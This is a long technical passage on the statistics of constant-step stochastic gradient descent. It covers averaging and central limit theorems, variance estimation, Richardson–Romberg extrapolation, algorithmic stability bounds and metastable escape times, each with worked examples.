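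Li and colleagues show in their time series paper that, for strongly convex losses and gradient noise with finite variance, the error of θ̄ₖ is at most of order √(log log k / k) in almost every run. If the noise only has a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2, they show that the error is of smaller order than k^(1/p − 1). For p = 1.5, the run must be a thousand times longer to make that bound ten times smaller.

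Averages can converge even when the distribution does not. The chain that Wei and colleagues study for the median alternates forever between two halves of its grid, but it spends half its time on each, so its running average converges. If there are several stationary laws, the limit can differ from run to run. In the double well with λ = 0.2, the running average converges to a value near 1 for half of the runs that start on the ridge and to a value near −1 for the other half.

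### From dependent terms to a martingale

The central limit theorem describes the remaining error. For large k, √k(θ̄ₖ − m) is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance σ², the long-run variance. Successive iterates are dependent, so the textbook theorem for independent draws does not apply. The usual proof first solves the Poisson equation,

ψ(θ) − Pψ(θ) = φ(θ) − ∫φ dπᵧ,

where Pψ(θ) is the mean of ψ one step after a start at θ. The solution is

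ψ(θ) = Σ (Pⁱφ(θ) − ∫φ dπᵧ), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …,

which is the total amount by which a run from θ will exceed the stationary mean of φ, on average, over its whole future. Geometric ergodicity makes the terms shrink exponentially, so the sum is finite. Dieuleveut and colleagues use their coupling bound to show that ψ changes no faster than a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

Now we can replace each φ(θᵢ) − ∫φ dπᵧ by ψ(θᵢ) − Pψ(θᵢ) and regroup the terms:

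Σ (φ(θᵢ) − ∫φ dπᵧ) = ψ(θ₀) − ψ(θₖ) + Σ (ψ(θᵢ₊₁) − Pψ(θᵢ)),

with both sums over i from 0 to k − 1. Each term in the last sum has mean zero given everything that happened before it, so the sum is a martingale. Its terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and a central limit theorem for martingales applies. The remainder ψ(θ₀) − ψ(θₖ) does not grow with k, so it disappears after division by √k.

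In the solvable chain, φ(θ) = θ gives Pⁱφ(θ) = (1 − γh)ⁱθ and therefore ψ(θ) = θ/(γh), or 10θ for our numbers. The decomposition becomes

θ̄ₖ = (θ₀ − θₖ)/(γhk) − (s/h) × (average of ξ₁, …, ξₖ).

The second term is an average of independent draws, so σ² = s²/h², which is 1.0 here and does not depend on the step size.

### The long-run variance

Another formula for σ² adds up the covariances between a stationary iterate and all the others:

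σ² = c₀ + 2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …),

where cⱼ is the covariance between iterates j steps apart. In the solvable chain, cⱼ = v(1 − γh)ʲ, where v is the stationary variance. For γ = 0.1 this gives 0.053 × (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, as before. Nineteen successive iterates therefore contain about as much information about the mean as one independent draw from πᵧ. Someone who treated the iterates as independent would report an interval √19, or about 4.4, times too narrow, and a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the true mean only about 35 per cent of the time.

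| Step size γ | Stationary variance | Long-run variance | Width of the naive interval ÷ correct width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 1 | 4.4 |

At γ = 1.9 the naive interval is too wide. The iterate overshoots at every step, so its errors alternate in sign and largely cancel in the average.

The step size does matter when the noise grows with the distance from the minimiser. For least squares with one standard normal feature and label noise of variance 1, the same sum gives

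σ² = (2 − γ)/(2 − 3γ),

which is 1.12 at γ = 0.1 and 3 at γ = 0.5. It becomes infinite at γ = 2/3, together with the stationary variance.

With several parameters and a small step, the long-run covariance matrix is H⁻¹CH⁻¹, where H is the Hessian at the minimiser and C is the covariance of the gradient noise there. No well-behaved estimator does better for large samples. Averaging also corrects the shape of the spread, which is wrong when single iterates are used as approximate posterior samples. In the regression with curvatures 1 and 0.01, C equals H, and single iterates spread equally in both directions. The average of k iterates has standard deviations of about 1/√k and 10/√k. After 10,000 fresh examples these are 0.01 and 0.1, the same as the posterior's.

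### The start and the bias

Averaging reduces fluctuations, but two other errors remain. One comes from the starting point, which affects θ̄ₖ long after it has stopped affecting the iterate. Dieuleveut and colleagues show that, for strongly convex losses and γ below 1/(2L), the mean of θ̄ₖ differs from m by ψ(θ₀)/k, up to an exponentially small term. The starting point therefore contributes a term of order 1/k² to the mean squared error, while the noise contributes σ²/k.

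In the solvable chain with θ₀ = 10, the mean of the iterate is within 0.0003 of zero after 100 steps. But the average of the first 1,000 iterates still has a bias of 10 × 10/1,000 = 0.1, about three times its standard deviation of 0.032. The bias and standard deviation become equal only at 10,000 steps. Discarding the first 100 iterates, known as burn-in, reduces the initial value's contribution to the average of the other 900 to about 0.000003.

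The other error is the stationary bias, m − θ*, which averaging does not reduce. For the penalised logistic loss with its minimum at ln 3, the bias was 0.028 at γ = 0.1 with noise variance 1. The curvature is 0.2875, so σ is about 1/0.2875 = 3.5. The next table assumes that the starting point has no influence and that the user knows σ exactly.

| Iterates averaged | Standard error | Bias ÷ standard error | Chance that a 95% interval contains θ* |
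|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.82 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 2.6 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0035 | 8.2 | practically zero |

The intervals are correct for m at every run length, but as intervals for θ* they get worse as the run gets longer, because they shrink around m rather than θ*.

A smaller step size reduces the bias, but the effect of the starting point takes longer to fade. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, quantify this trade-off. Multiplying the error by √k keeps its random part at a fixed size. The bias is then of order γ√k, and the starting point contributes a term of order 1/(γ√k). The product of these two orders does not depend on γ or k, so no choice of step size can make both terms disappear.

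Burn-in removes the starting point's contribution to the average, so the user can choose a small step. Keslin and Wu prove that the average is centred on θ* in the limit if γ = k^(−a), with a between 1/2 and 1, and the user discards on the order of (log k)/γ initial iterates.

### Richardson–Romberg extrapolation

The alternative is to cancel the leading term of the bias by Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues also apply to shuffled data. The estimate is

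2θ̄ₖ(γ) − θ̄ₖ(2γ)

in which the terms proportional to γ cancel. Dieuleveut and colleagues brought this device from numerical analysis to constant-step SGD. Its cost is a second run and somewhat more sensitivity to the start. In the solvable chain, the start's contribution is 1.5 times as large as for the single run with step γ.

The variance depends on whether the two runs use the same samples. If the runs are independent, their variances add with weights 4 and 1, so the long-run variance is five times that of a single run and intervals are 2.2 times as wide. Keslin and Wu show that if both runs use the same samples, the long-run variance stays at its single-run value in the small-step limit. In the solvable chain, this is because the noise part of the average, −(s/h) times the average of the ξ's, is the same for every step size, so doubling it and subtracting it once leaves a single copy.

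In the simulated logistic regressions of Dieuleveut and colleagues, with 4 and 12 parameters, the extrapolated average levelled off at a much lower error than the plain one. Early in the run it also beat SGD with steps that decay like 1/√k, because it forgot the start faster. They then combined three runs,

(8/3) θ̄ₖ(γ) − 2 θ̄ₖ(2γ) + (1/3) θ̄ₖ(4γ),

which cancels the terms in γ and γ² together, and saw no levelling off at all. Li and colleagues later gave weights for any three distinct step sizes and proved that what remains of the bias is of order γ^(5/2). Their printed formula for the coefficient of γ again lacks the factor −1/2, but this does no harm here, since extrapolation only needs the coefficient to be the same at every step size.

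These results describe the limit of a very long run. Sheshukova and colleagues, in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, bound the error after a finite number of steps for strongly convex losses. They run SGD for 2k steps, average the second half, extrapolate, and obtain a root mean square error of at most

√(tr Σ)/√k + constant/k^(3/4) + a term for the start,

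where Σ is the optimal covariance matrix, H⁻¹CH⁻¹. Earlier analyses of plain averaging had k^(2/3) or k^(5/8) in the second denominator.

The step size γ is of order 1/√k, so the run length k has to be fixed in advance. Without extrapolation, a step of this size leaves a bias of order 1/√k, the same order as the random error. Extrapolation removes the leading term of the bias and leaves a remainder of order at most γ^(3/2), or k^(−3/4). The proof measures distance by multiplying the gap between two iterates by the sum of their distances from θ* and a constant times √γ. For two stationary iterates, this product has a mean of order γ, whereas their ordinary distance is of order √γ. The extra factor of √γ controls the smaller error terms.

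Keslin and Wu tested the cancellation on a regularised logistic regression with heavy-tailed weights on the observations. They simulated 12,000 runs of 262,144 steps at γ = 1/128, all starting at the minimiser. Extrapolation lowered the mean of √k times the error by 0.2230 ± 0.0004, compared with a theoretical prediction of 0.2234.

### What an interval means when the loss is not convex

Yu and colleagues' central limit theorem holds under the same assumptions as their ergodicity result. For any function φ that grows at most linearly, and from any starting point, the average of φ(θᵢ) over a long run is approximately Gaussian around ∫φ dπᵧ. The asymptotic variance is again the sum of autocovariances.

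Intervals based on this theorem estimate a stationary mean, which need not be near any minimum. For example, f(x) = x²/2 + 2 cos x has minima at about ±1.90 and a local maximum at 0. With Gaussian noise added to the gradient, the stationary mean is exactly 0 by symmetry. Averaging the iterates over longer runs therefore gives narrower intervals around 0, the highest point between the two minima. For a loss like this, a more useful choice of φ is one that measures the share of time the run spends on each side of 0. The theorem covers such a φ because it is bounded, but it doesn't cover the loss itself, which grows quadratically.

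Yu and colleagues also bound the distance between ∫φ dπᵧ and the value of φ at a critical point. Without further assumptions, the bound does not shrink with the step size γ, and it is very loose. For their example x² + 10 sin x with φ(x) = x, the bound exceeds 4,000, while the two minima are about 5 apart. They get bounds that shrink with γ only after adding conditions on the shape of the loss near its critical points.

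### Estimating the variance from one run

Reporting an interval requires an estimate of σ². The batch means method cuts the run into blocks of ℓ iterates, averages each block, and multiplies the variance of the block averages by ℓ. If the blocks are much longer than the chain's correlation time, their averages are nearly independent and the estimate is nearly unbiased. But longer blocks also leave fewer averages, which makes the estimate more variable. The figures below are for the solvable chain with γ = 0.1 and a run of 10,000 steps, where the true σ² is 1.0.

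| Block length ℓ | Number of blocks | Mean estimate of σ² | Typical random error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.053 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 47% |

Li and colleagues let the block length grow in proportion to k^(1/3) during the run, and update the estimate after every step without storing past iterates. The mean squared error of the estimate then falls like k^(−2/3). They call this rate optimal for dependent data, but their second estimator improves on it. It uses blocks whose length grows only like log k, and leaves out the iterates near the start of each block, which have too few predecessors in the block to pair with. Its mean squared error is of order (log k)/k. Such short blocks are enough because the autocovariances of SGD fall exponentially. But both rates assume a fixed γ, and the number of steps over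 which iterates stay correlated is proportional to 1/γ, so a step size ten times smaller requires blocks about ten times longer.

Keslin and Wu use a plug-in estimator instead. They average the sample Hessians along the run to estimate H, average the outer products of the sample gradients to estimate C, and combine the two into H⁻¹CH⁻¹. This avoids blocks but requires second derivatives and the inverse of a d × d matrix. The estimator is consistent only as γ shrinks. In the solvable chain at γ = 0.1, the gradient estimates have variance 1.053 because the iterate moves around, so the plug-in value settles 5 per cent too high.

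They also address the common habit of watching a run and stopping when the result looks good, which invalidates ordinary intervals. Their simultaneous intervals are valid at every step after a chosen fraction of the run. Allowing stopping at any point in the last 90 per cent of the run raises the multiplier for 95 per cent coverage from 1.96 to about 2.84, which makes the interval 45 per cent wider.

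All these intervals concern the loss SGD samples from. If SGD samples with replacement from n stored examples, the average converges to a point determined by those examples, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only n of them. After 100 passes, an interval for the parameters of the wider population would be about ten times too narrow. In the simplest case, a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the population value only 15 per cent of the time.

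### Single iterates, whole paths and many parameters

Sometimes the last iterate is of interest instead of the average. In *Gaussian Approximation and Concentration of Constant Learning-Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a central limit theorem for single iterates from any fixed start. They also bound the error in the probabilities given by the Gaussian approximation (a Berry–Esseen bound) and the probability of large deviations. Intervals based on these results have a width of order √γ, however long the run.

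Keslin and Wu extend the approximation from one iterate to a stretch of the path. After burn-in, they construct a Gaussian process alongside SGD and bound the largest gap between the two over about 1/γ steps. This makes it possible to estimate the probability that a run ever crosses a given limit. In a simulated portfolio problem where SGD sets the holdings, the Gaussian process gave a 23.978 per cent probability that wealth would fall to zero within 4,096 steps, and direct simulation gave 23.972 per cent.

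When there are very many parameters, a small average error can hide a large error in one of them. In their 2025 paper on high-dimensional SGD, Li and colleagues bound the largest error in any single parameter. For a stationary iterate the bound is of order

M √(γ max(q, s)),

where q is the order of the moment, s is about log d, and M measures the size of the gradient noise at the minimiser. Going from a thousand parameters to a million raises s from 8 to 14 and the square root by only about a third, though M can also grow with d. The step size must be below a seventh of their limit for contraction. They also derive the number of steps after which the averaged iterate is within a given error of θ* with a given probability. The tail bound behind this allows for gradient noise with only a finite number of moments.

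### Averaging the weights of an image generator

Developers of large image generators usually evaluate an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights:

EMAₖ = β EMAₖ₋₁ + (1 − β) θₖ.

The EMA gives recent iterates the most weight, so the influence of the start disappears by itself. In the solvable chain with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.999, the EMA has about a tenth of the standard deviation of a single iterate, about the same as a plain average over 2,000 steps. Some noise always remains because the EMA's effective window has a fixed length. Hu and colleagues also give an exact example of the remaining bias. For the convex loss x²/2 + a(sin x − x), with a between 0 and 1, the minimiser is 0, but Gaussian noise gives every stationary average a positive mean. With a = 0.5, unit noise and γ = 0.1, this mean is about 0.013. At β = 0.9999 the standard deviation of the EMA is about 0.007, so most of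 the squared error is bias.

They then compared three recipes for training a 675-million-parameter diffusion model on 256 × 256 ImageNet images in batches of 128. The baseline used a constant learning rate of 0.0001 with EMA. The second recipe added a learning rate decay over 40,000 steps, starting from five different points in the run. The third was Schedule-Free, which computes gradients at a mixture of the current weights and their running average, and uses the average for evaluation.

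They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. Decay with EMA beat the baseline at four of the five starting points, but decay without EMA did not. In the branch from 360,000 to 400,000 steps, for example, the FID was 9.49 with decay alone, 9.12 with decay and EMA, and 9.21 for the baseline. Schedule-Free reached 9.05 at the same point. At 800,000 steps, measured with a larger sample of images, Schedule-Free scored 1.87 and the baseline 2.08.

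The results fit the theory in that averaging helps a great deal but is not optimal. They don't show that stationary bias limits the baseline. The training used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients and stores information about past ones, so the weights alone are not a Markov chain and the theorems above do not apply. Schedule-Free also ran at four times the baseline's learning rate, at which ordinary AdamW broke down after about 219,000 steps. Its advantage in training loss came mostly from an auxiliary term that aligns the model's internal features with those of another network, while the main image-denoising loss was nearly the same. The FID figures at 400,000 steps are averages over three random seeds, but the seeds vary only the generated images, not the training run, so the figures don't measure how much retraining would change the result.

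## How far does the stationary law move when one training example changes?

The stationary law of SGD on a finite dataset depends on every training example. If replacing any single example barely moves the law, the parameters cannot be closely fitted to individual examples, and the training loss is a good estimate of the loss on new data. Learning theorists call this insensitivity algorithmic stability.

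Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) applied the idea to SGD in *Train faster, generalize better*. They call a randomised algorithm ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set changes the trained model's expected loss on any given test point by at most ε. The expected gap between training and test loss is then also at most ε.

The proof relabels the examples. Suppose one model is trained on z₁, …, zₙ and tested on a fresh example z′. A second model is trained on the same examples with zᵢ replaced by z′, and is also tested on z′. Since all the examples come from the same distribution, the second model's expected loss on z′ equals the first model's expected training loss on zᵢ. The expected training and test losses are therefore the expected losses at z′ of two models whose datasets differ in one example. Stability guarantees only that these two losses are close, so an algorithm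 that ignores its data has ε = 0 even though it learns nothing.

### The gap between two coupled runs

Two copies of SGD, one on each dataset, start from the same point and draw the same positions in their datasets at every step. This is synchronous coupling, except that the two datasets hold different examples at one position. We assume that the loss on every example has curvature between μ > 0 and L, that the step size γ is at most 2/(μ + L), and that every sample gradient has norm at most G in the region the runs visit.

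When the draw is an example that both datasets contain, the distance δ between the copies shrinks to at most (1 − γμ)δ. With probability 1/n the draw hits the replaced example. Applying the old example's update to both copies would still shrink the distance, and switching one copy to the new example's gradient then moves it by at most 2γG. On average,

E δₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γμ) E δₖ + 2γG/n.

Summing the geometric series gives

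E δₖ ≤ (2G/(μn)) (1 − (1 − γμ)ᵏ) < 2G/(μn).

With G = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the mean distance stays below 0.002 for any number of steps. The step size cancels because a larger step adds a larger difference but also shrinks existing differences faster. The batch size cancels too, since a batch of b examples contains the replaced one b times as often but divides its gradient by b. As k grows, the same bound, 2G/(μn), carries over to the W₁ distance between the two stationary laws. If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, ε is at most 2G²/(μn).

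Estimating a mean shows how tight these bounds are. Let fᵢ(θ) = (θ − xᵢ)²/2, where each xᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then μ = 1, and a run that starts between −1 and 1 stays there if γ ≤ 1, so G = 2. The bounds are 4/n for the parameter and 8/n for the loss. Changing one example from −1 to 1 actually moves the stationary law by exactly 2/n, and the expected gap between test and training loss is exactly 1/n. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, that gap is 0.0001, while sampling noise adds about 0.026 to both losses.

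In this case, the copies are practically identical for most of the run. Each draw of the replaced example puts them about 0.2 apart, but 50 steps later they are again within about 0.001 of each other. The gap has a mean of 0.0002 but a root mean square of 0.0046, so a proof that tracks squared distances tends to give a rate of n^(−1/2) instead of 1/n.

A strongly convex loss cannot have bounded gradients on the whole space, so Hardt and colleagues project the iterate back onto a ball after each step. This projection never increases the distance between copies. If a penalty μ‖θ‖²/2 is added to a nonnegative loss that equals 1 at the origin, the minimiser lies within √(2/μ) of the origin (about 4.5 for μ = 0.1), so a ball of that radius is large enough.

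The same calculation works under a weaker curvature condition, where only the average loss is strongly convex. Under the assumptions of Dieuleveut and colleagues' coupling bound, it gives 2G/(μn(1 − γL/2)), which is twice the earlier bound at γ = 1/L.

### Any small change to the kernel

The argument applies to any change in the transition kernel. Suppose P contracts W₁ distances by a factor ρ at every step, and that P′ is a second kernel for which one step from any θ lands within W₁ distance e of one step under P. If π and π′ are their stationary laws and both have finite means, then

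W₁(π, π′) ≤ W₁(πP, π′P) + W₁(π′P, π′P′) ≤ ρW₁(π, π′) + e,

and therefore

W₁(π, π′) ≤ e/(1 − ρ).

This bound requires only the first chain to contract. For SGD with one example replaced, e = 2γG/n and ρ = 1 − γμ, so the bound e/(1 − ρ) is again 2G/(μn).

Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, prove a more flexible version. If the distance after k steps shrinks only like Cρᵏ, their bound has an extra factor C. If the difference between the kernels grows with distance from the origin, as it does for unbounded gradients, they measure it relative to a function V that satisfies a drift condition for the second chain. They also show that the bound cannot be improved in general for an autoregressive model. The solvable Gaussian chain is such a model. Adding a constant c to every gradient shifts each step by γc and the stationary mean by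 c/h, which is exactly e/(1 − ρ).

Changing the step size also moves the stationary law, often farther than changing one training example does. In the solvable chain with h = s = 1, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.11 moves the stationary law by 0.012 in W₂. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which treats SGD as a nonlinear time series, differentiates the whole run with respect to γ. The derivative follows a linear recursion and converges to a stationary process from any start. Users can reconstruct runs at nearby step sizes from these derivatives without rerunning SGD.

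### Bounds that grow with training time

Outside the strongly convex case, the bounds of Hardt and colleagues get worse as training continues. If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, a step on a shared example never increases the distance between the copies but may not reduce it, so the injected differences accumulate. If the losses are non-convex with curvature at most L in absolute value, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by 1 + γL. The next table gives the resulting bounds on ε for a constant step size γ = 0.1, with G = L = 1, n = 10,000 and, in the first row, μ = 0.1.

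| Loss on each example | Bound after k steps | After 1 pass | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 2G²/(μn) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Convex | 2γG²k/n | 0.2 | 20 |
| Non-convex | (2G²/(Ln))((1 + γL)ᵏ − 1) | 10⁴¹⁰ | 10⁴¹³⁸⁹ |

The linear growth in the middle row occurs in the random walk where half the examples have loss θ and half have loss −θ, when we replace one loss −θ with θ. Each draw of that example moves the copies 2γ further apart, and no other draw changes the gap, so the mean gap after k steps is exactly 2γk/n.

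For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues get a useful bound by letting the step size shrink like c/k. The two runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example, which typically takes many iterations, so the step size is already small when they begin to differ. With Lc = 1, the bound grows like √k/n. This explains why a short enough run generalises, but it does not cover a constant step size.

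In *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, Fabiani (2026) uses control theory to treat the replaced example as a disturbance that enters at every step, which the algorithm either dissipates or lets build up. Fabiani bounds the size of the disturbance separately from the factor by which the dynamics amplify it, and computes that factor by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The analysis uses deterministic updates, such as full gradient descent, and covers momentum methods, whose updates may not contract ordinary distance even when they converge.

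A method can converge quickly to a minimum and still be unstable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that, for general convex losses, the sensitivity of Nesterov's accelerated method can grow at least exponentially with the number of steps. Rounding can also invalidate a stability bound. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) studies SGD with parameters confined to a grid, where two nearby points may round to different grid points. The convex bound still holds for one parameter, with a small correction for the grid spacing, but with more than one the sensitivity can grow like k² during the first pass.

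### Non-convex losses with added noise

*Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2023) turns the perturbation theorem into a three-step method. The steps are to prove that SGD is geometrically ergodic, find a drift function, and bound the difference between the kernels for the two datasets. In a geometrically ergodic chain, the effect of old differences decays exponentially, so the stability bound need not grow with training time.

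For non-convex losses they add noise with a positive density to every step. They assume bounded data and, for every example, a version of dissipativity for pairs of points,

⟨∇fᵢ(θ) − ∇fᵢ(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ m‖θ − θ′‖² − K.

Harris's theorem then gives ergodicity, and for small steps the W₁ distance between the two runs is at most a constant times b/n at every time. The batch size b no longer cancels because the weighted total variation distance in Harris's theorem gives full weight to every batch that contains the replaced example, however little that example changes the average gradient.

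The constant can be enormous because it contains 1/(1 − ρ). For the loss x² + 10 sin x with γ = 0.05 and unit gradient noise, the one-step overlap was about 10⁻⁵²⁷⁹. A stability bound based on that overlap would be informative only for datasets of more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ examples. The theorem shows that the sensitivity stops growing and vanishes as n increases, but not that it is small for any real dataset.

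Zhu and colleagues credit Farghly and Rebeschini's *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (2021) with the first time-uniform stability bound of this kind, for Gaussian noise. *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) extends such bounds to momentum and to added heavy-tailed noise, again under dissipativity. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) instead derives time-independent bounds from the information that the parameters carry about the data, and these bounds stay finite as the step size goes to zero.

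### What happens without the noise

Without added noise, the chain may fail the first step of the recipe. In that case, Zhu and colleagues bound the squared W₂ distance directly, by terms of order 1/n plus 2K/m. The 2K/m term depends on neither the running time nor n. For x² + 10 sin x one can take m = 1 and K = 100, so even with unlimited data the bound on the distance is about 14, while the two minima are about 5 apart.

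The proof is crude, but no proof could remove such a term altogether. Suppose the earlier double well f(x) = (1 − x²)²/4 now has n examples, half with loss f(x) + 0.2x and half with loss f(x) − 0.2x, so that a run starting at 1 never leaves the right-hand valley. If one example is replaced by f(x) + 0.5x, its push to the left exceeds the crossing threshold. Enough consecutive draws of this example carry the iterate into the left-hand valley, and no example can push it back. The only stationary law is now in the left-hand valley, so replacing one example has moved the limiting law of the run by about 2, however large n is.

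With γ = 0.1, the crossing takes about 42 consecutive draws of the new example. For n = 10,000, the probability of drawing it at every step in a given stretch of 42 is 10⁻¹⁶⁸, so both runs would stay on the right for any feasible length of training. The stationary law can therefore be extremely sensitive to one example even when the actual output of SGD is not.

Zhu and colleagues also state a 1/n bound on the p-th power of the W_p distance between stationary laws, for convex losses that need not be strongly convex, but no loss satisfies the bound's assumptions. For p between 1 and 2, one assumption requires the gradients at two points a distance d apart to differ by at least μd^(p−1), and another requires them to differ by at most a constant times d^(p/2). When d is small, the required minimum is larger than the allowed maximum.

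Even with strong convexity, the bound e/(1 − ρ) is large when the chain converges slowly. For G = 1 and n = 10,000, it rises from 0.002 to 0.2 if μ falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The gap can approach the bound only after on the order of 1/(γμ) steps. If the number of steps k is much smaller than that, the gap is at most about 2γGk/n, as in the convex case.

The bound is often pessimistic in flat directions. For small steps, replacing an example moves the stationary mean by approximately

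H⁻¹(∇f_old(θ*) − ∇f_new(θ*))/n,

where H is the Hessian at the minimiser θ*. The general bound allows both gradients to have length G and to point straight along the flattest direction. But if the variance of the sample gradient in each direction equals the curvature there, as in the correctly specified regression earlier, a typical replacement moves the mean by about 0.004 in a direction of curvature 0.001, fifty times less than the bound.

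### Bounds that do not need mixing

*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids the factor 1/(1 − ρ) by comparing the distribution of the parameters with a fixed reference distribution that does not depend on the data. The argument starts from the fact that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Markov chain's current distribution to any of its stationary laws never increases. This holds even if the chain does not converge or has several stationary laws.

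Their main case is gradient descent in continuous time with Gaussian noise at temperature 1/β, and with weight decay or a bounded region that matches the initial distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset, the expected test error exceeds the expected training error by at most

√((β × mean initial loss + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

at every time during training. There is no dependence on the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples, an initial loss of 0.69 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.19 for β = 1,000 and 0.59 for β = 10,000. Lowering β tightens the bound but adds noise, which can raise the training error. Harel and colleagues found settings in which the sum of the two was below 0.5 for neural networks on a few small two-class problems.

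The method needs a stationary law with a known density relative to the reference distribution. For SGD on a finite dataset, the stationary law may have no density, as in the Cantor example, and when a density exists it is rarely known. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, instead compare SGD with a second Markov chain that never uses the data. At each moment, the difference between the two kernels adds to the divergence, while the second chain's convergence reduces it. The same two effects determine e/(1 − ρ), but their bound holds for a run whose number of steps is random.

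In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) define stability through long-run averages of the loss rather than the parameters. These averages may agree between runs that end up in different places. They assume that the averages do not depend on the starting point, which is a weaker assumption than a unique stationary law. In the double well above, moving from one valley to the other changes the loss on an individual example, f(x) ± 0.2x, by about 0.4, but it barely changes the average over both kinds of example because the valleys are mirror images.

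## How long does a non-convex run take to reach its stationary law?

When SGD starts at x = 4 on the loss f(x) = x² + 10 sin x, with γ = 0.05 and Gaussian gradient noise of standard deviation s = 1, it settles around the nearby minimum at x = 3.84. The curvature there is 8.4, so the exact starting point has little effect after about nine steps. From then on, the iterates stay around 3.84 with a standard deviation of 0.06, their histogram barely changes, and most checks would suggest that the run is stationary. But the chain has only one stationary law, as the drift proof for this loss established, and almost all of its probability is in the other valley, around −1.31, where the loss is 16.3 lower.

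The run has reached a local equilibrium, which describes where the iterate will be while it stays in its current valley. The stationary law also describes how often the chain visits each valley over unlimited time. A chain that settles quickly within a valley but leaves it extremely rarely is called metastable.

### Fast within a valley, slow between valleys

*The mixing time of Mean-Field Gibbs-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) separates the two time scales. For SGD confined to a region around a single minimum, mixing takes

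(q/(2γ)) log(1/γ)

steps for some constant q, up to a term of order 1/γ. A quadratic explains the form. The stationary law has a width of order √γ, so an offset of 1 must shrink to about √γ before the starting point stops mattering. At a rate of γh per step, this takes log(1/γ)/(2γh) steps. If the loss has a second local minimum with positive curvature, the mixing time becomes exponential in 1/γ.

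For a single parameter, a formula that Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 gives the time to cross a ridge. Applied to the diffusion that matches SGD with Gaussian noise, it puts the mean number of steps at about

(2π / (γ√(h|hᵣ|))) × exp(2Δ/(γs²)),

where Δ is the height of the ridge above the starting minimum, h the curvature at that minimum and hᵣ the curvature at the ridge. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) dates the first rigorous proof to 2004, and *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula* (2022) treats minima and ridges whose curvature vanishes. In the example Δ = 4.78, h = 8.4 and hᵣ = −7.2. The last column below comes from the Gibbs law of the same diffusion.

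| Noise s | Exponent 2Δ/(γs²) | Steps to leave the valley at 3.84 | Share of the stationary law in that valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁻²⁸² |
| 3 | 21 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³² |
| 5 | 7.6 | 34,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 1.9 | 110 | 0.002 |

The formula assumes a large exponent, so the figure of 110 steps is only a rough guide. At s = 10 the noise in a single step moves the iterate by about 0.5, and the ridge is only 1.9 away.

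At s = 1 the chain is geometrically ergodic, but its true 1 − ρ is around 10⁻⁸⁴, so it mixes too slowly for anyone to observe. The lower bound on 1 − ρ from Harris's theorem was thousands of orders of magnitude smaller, so most of the slowness it implied came from the method of proof, and the rest is a property of the chain.

The time depends heavily on where the run starts. A run that starts at −1 is already in the valley that holds nearly all the stationary probability, so its distribution is extremely close to the stationary law in total variation within a few dozen steps. The distance stays almost 1 for any feasible number of steps if the run starts at 4 instead.

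### The cost of a climb

The exponent in Kramers's formula has a simple origin. Let the iterate follow a path x(t), where t is the number of steps multiplied by γ. Gradient descent alone would move at velocity −f′(x), so the noise must supply the difference, ẋ + f′(x), where ẋ is the velocity of the path. Gaussian noise does this at a given step with a probability of order exp(−(ẋ + f′)²/(2s²)). Since one unit of t contains 1/γ steps, the whole path has a probability of roughly exp(−S/γ), with

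S = ∫ (ẋ + f′(x))²/(2s²) dt.

S is the action of the path. Gradient descent has zero action because it follows ẋ = −f′. For a climb, we can write (ẋ + f′)² as (ẋ − f′)² + 4f′ẋ. The second term integrates to four times the rise in loss, Δ, on any path, so the climb with the least action makes the first term zero by following ẋ = f′. This path retraces gradient descent backwards, and its action is 2Δ/s².

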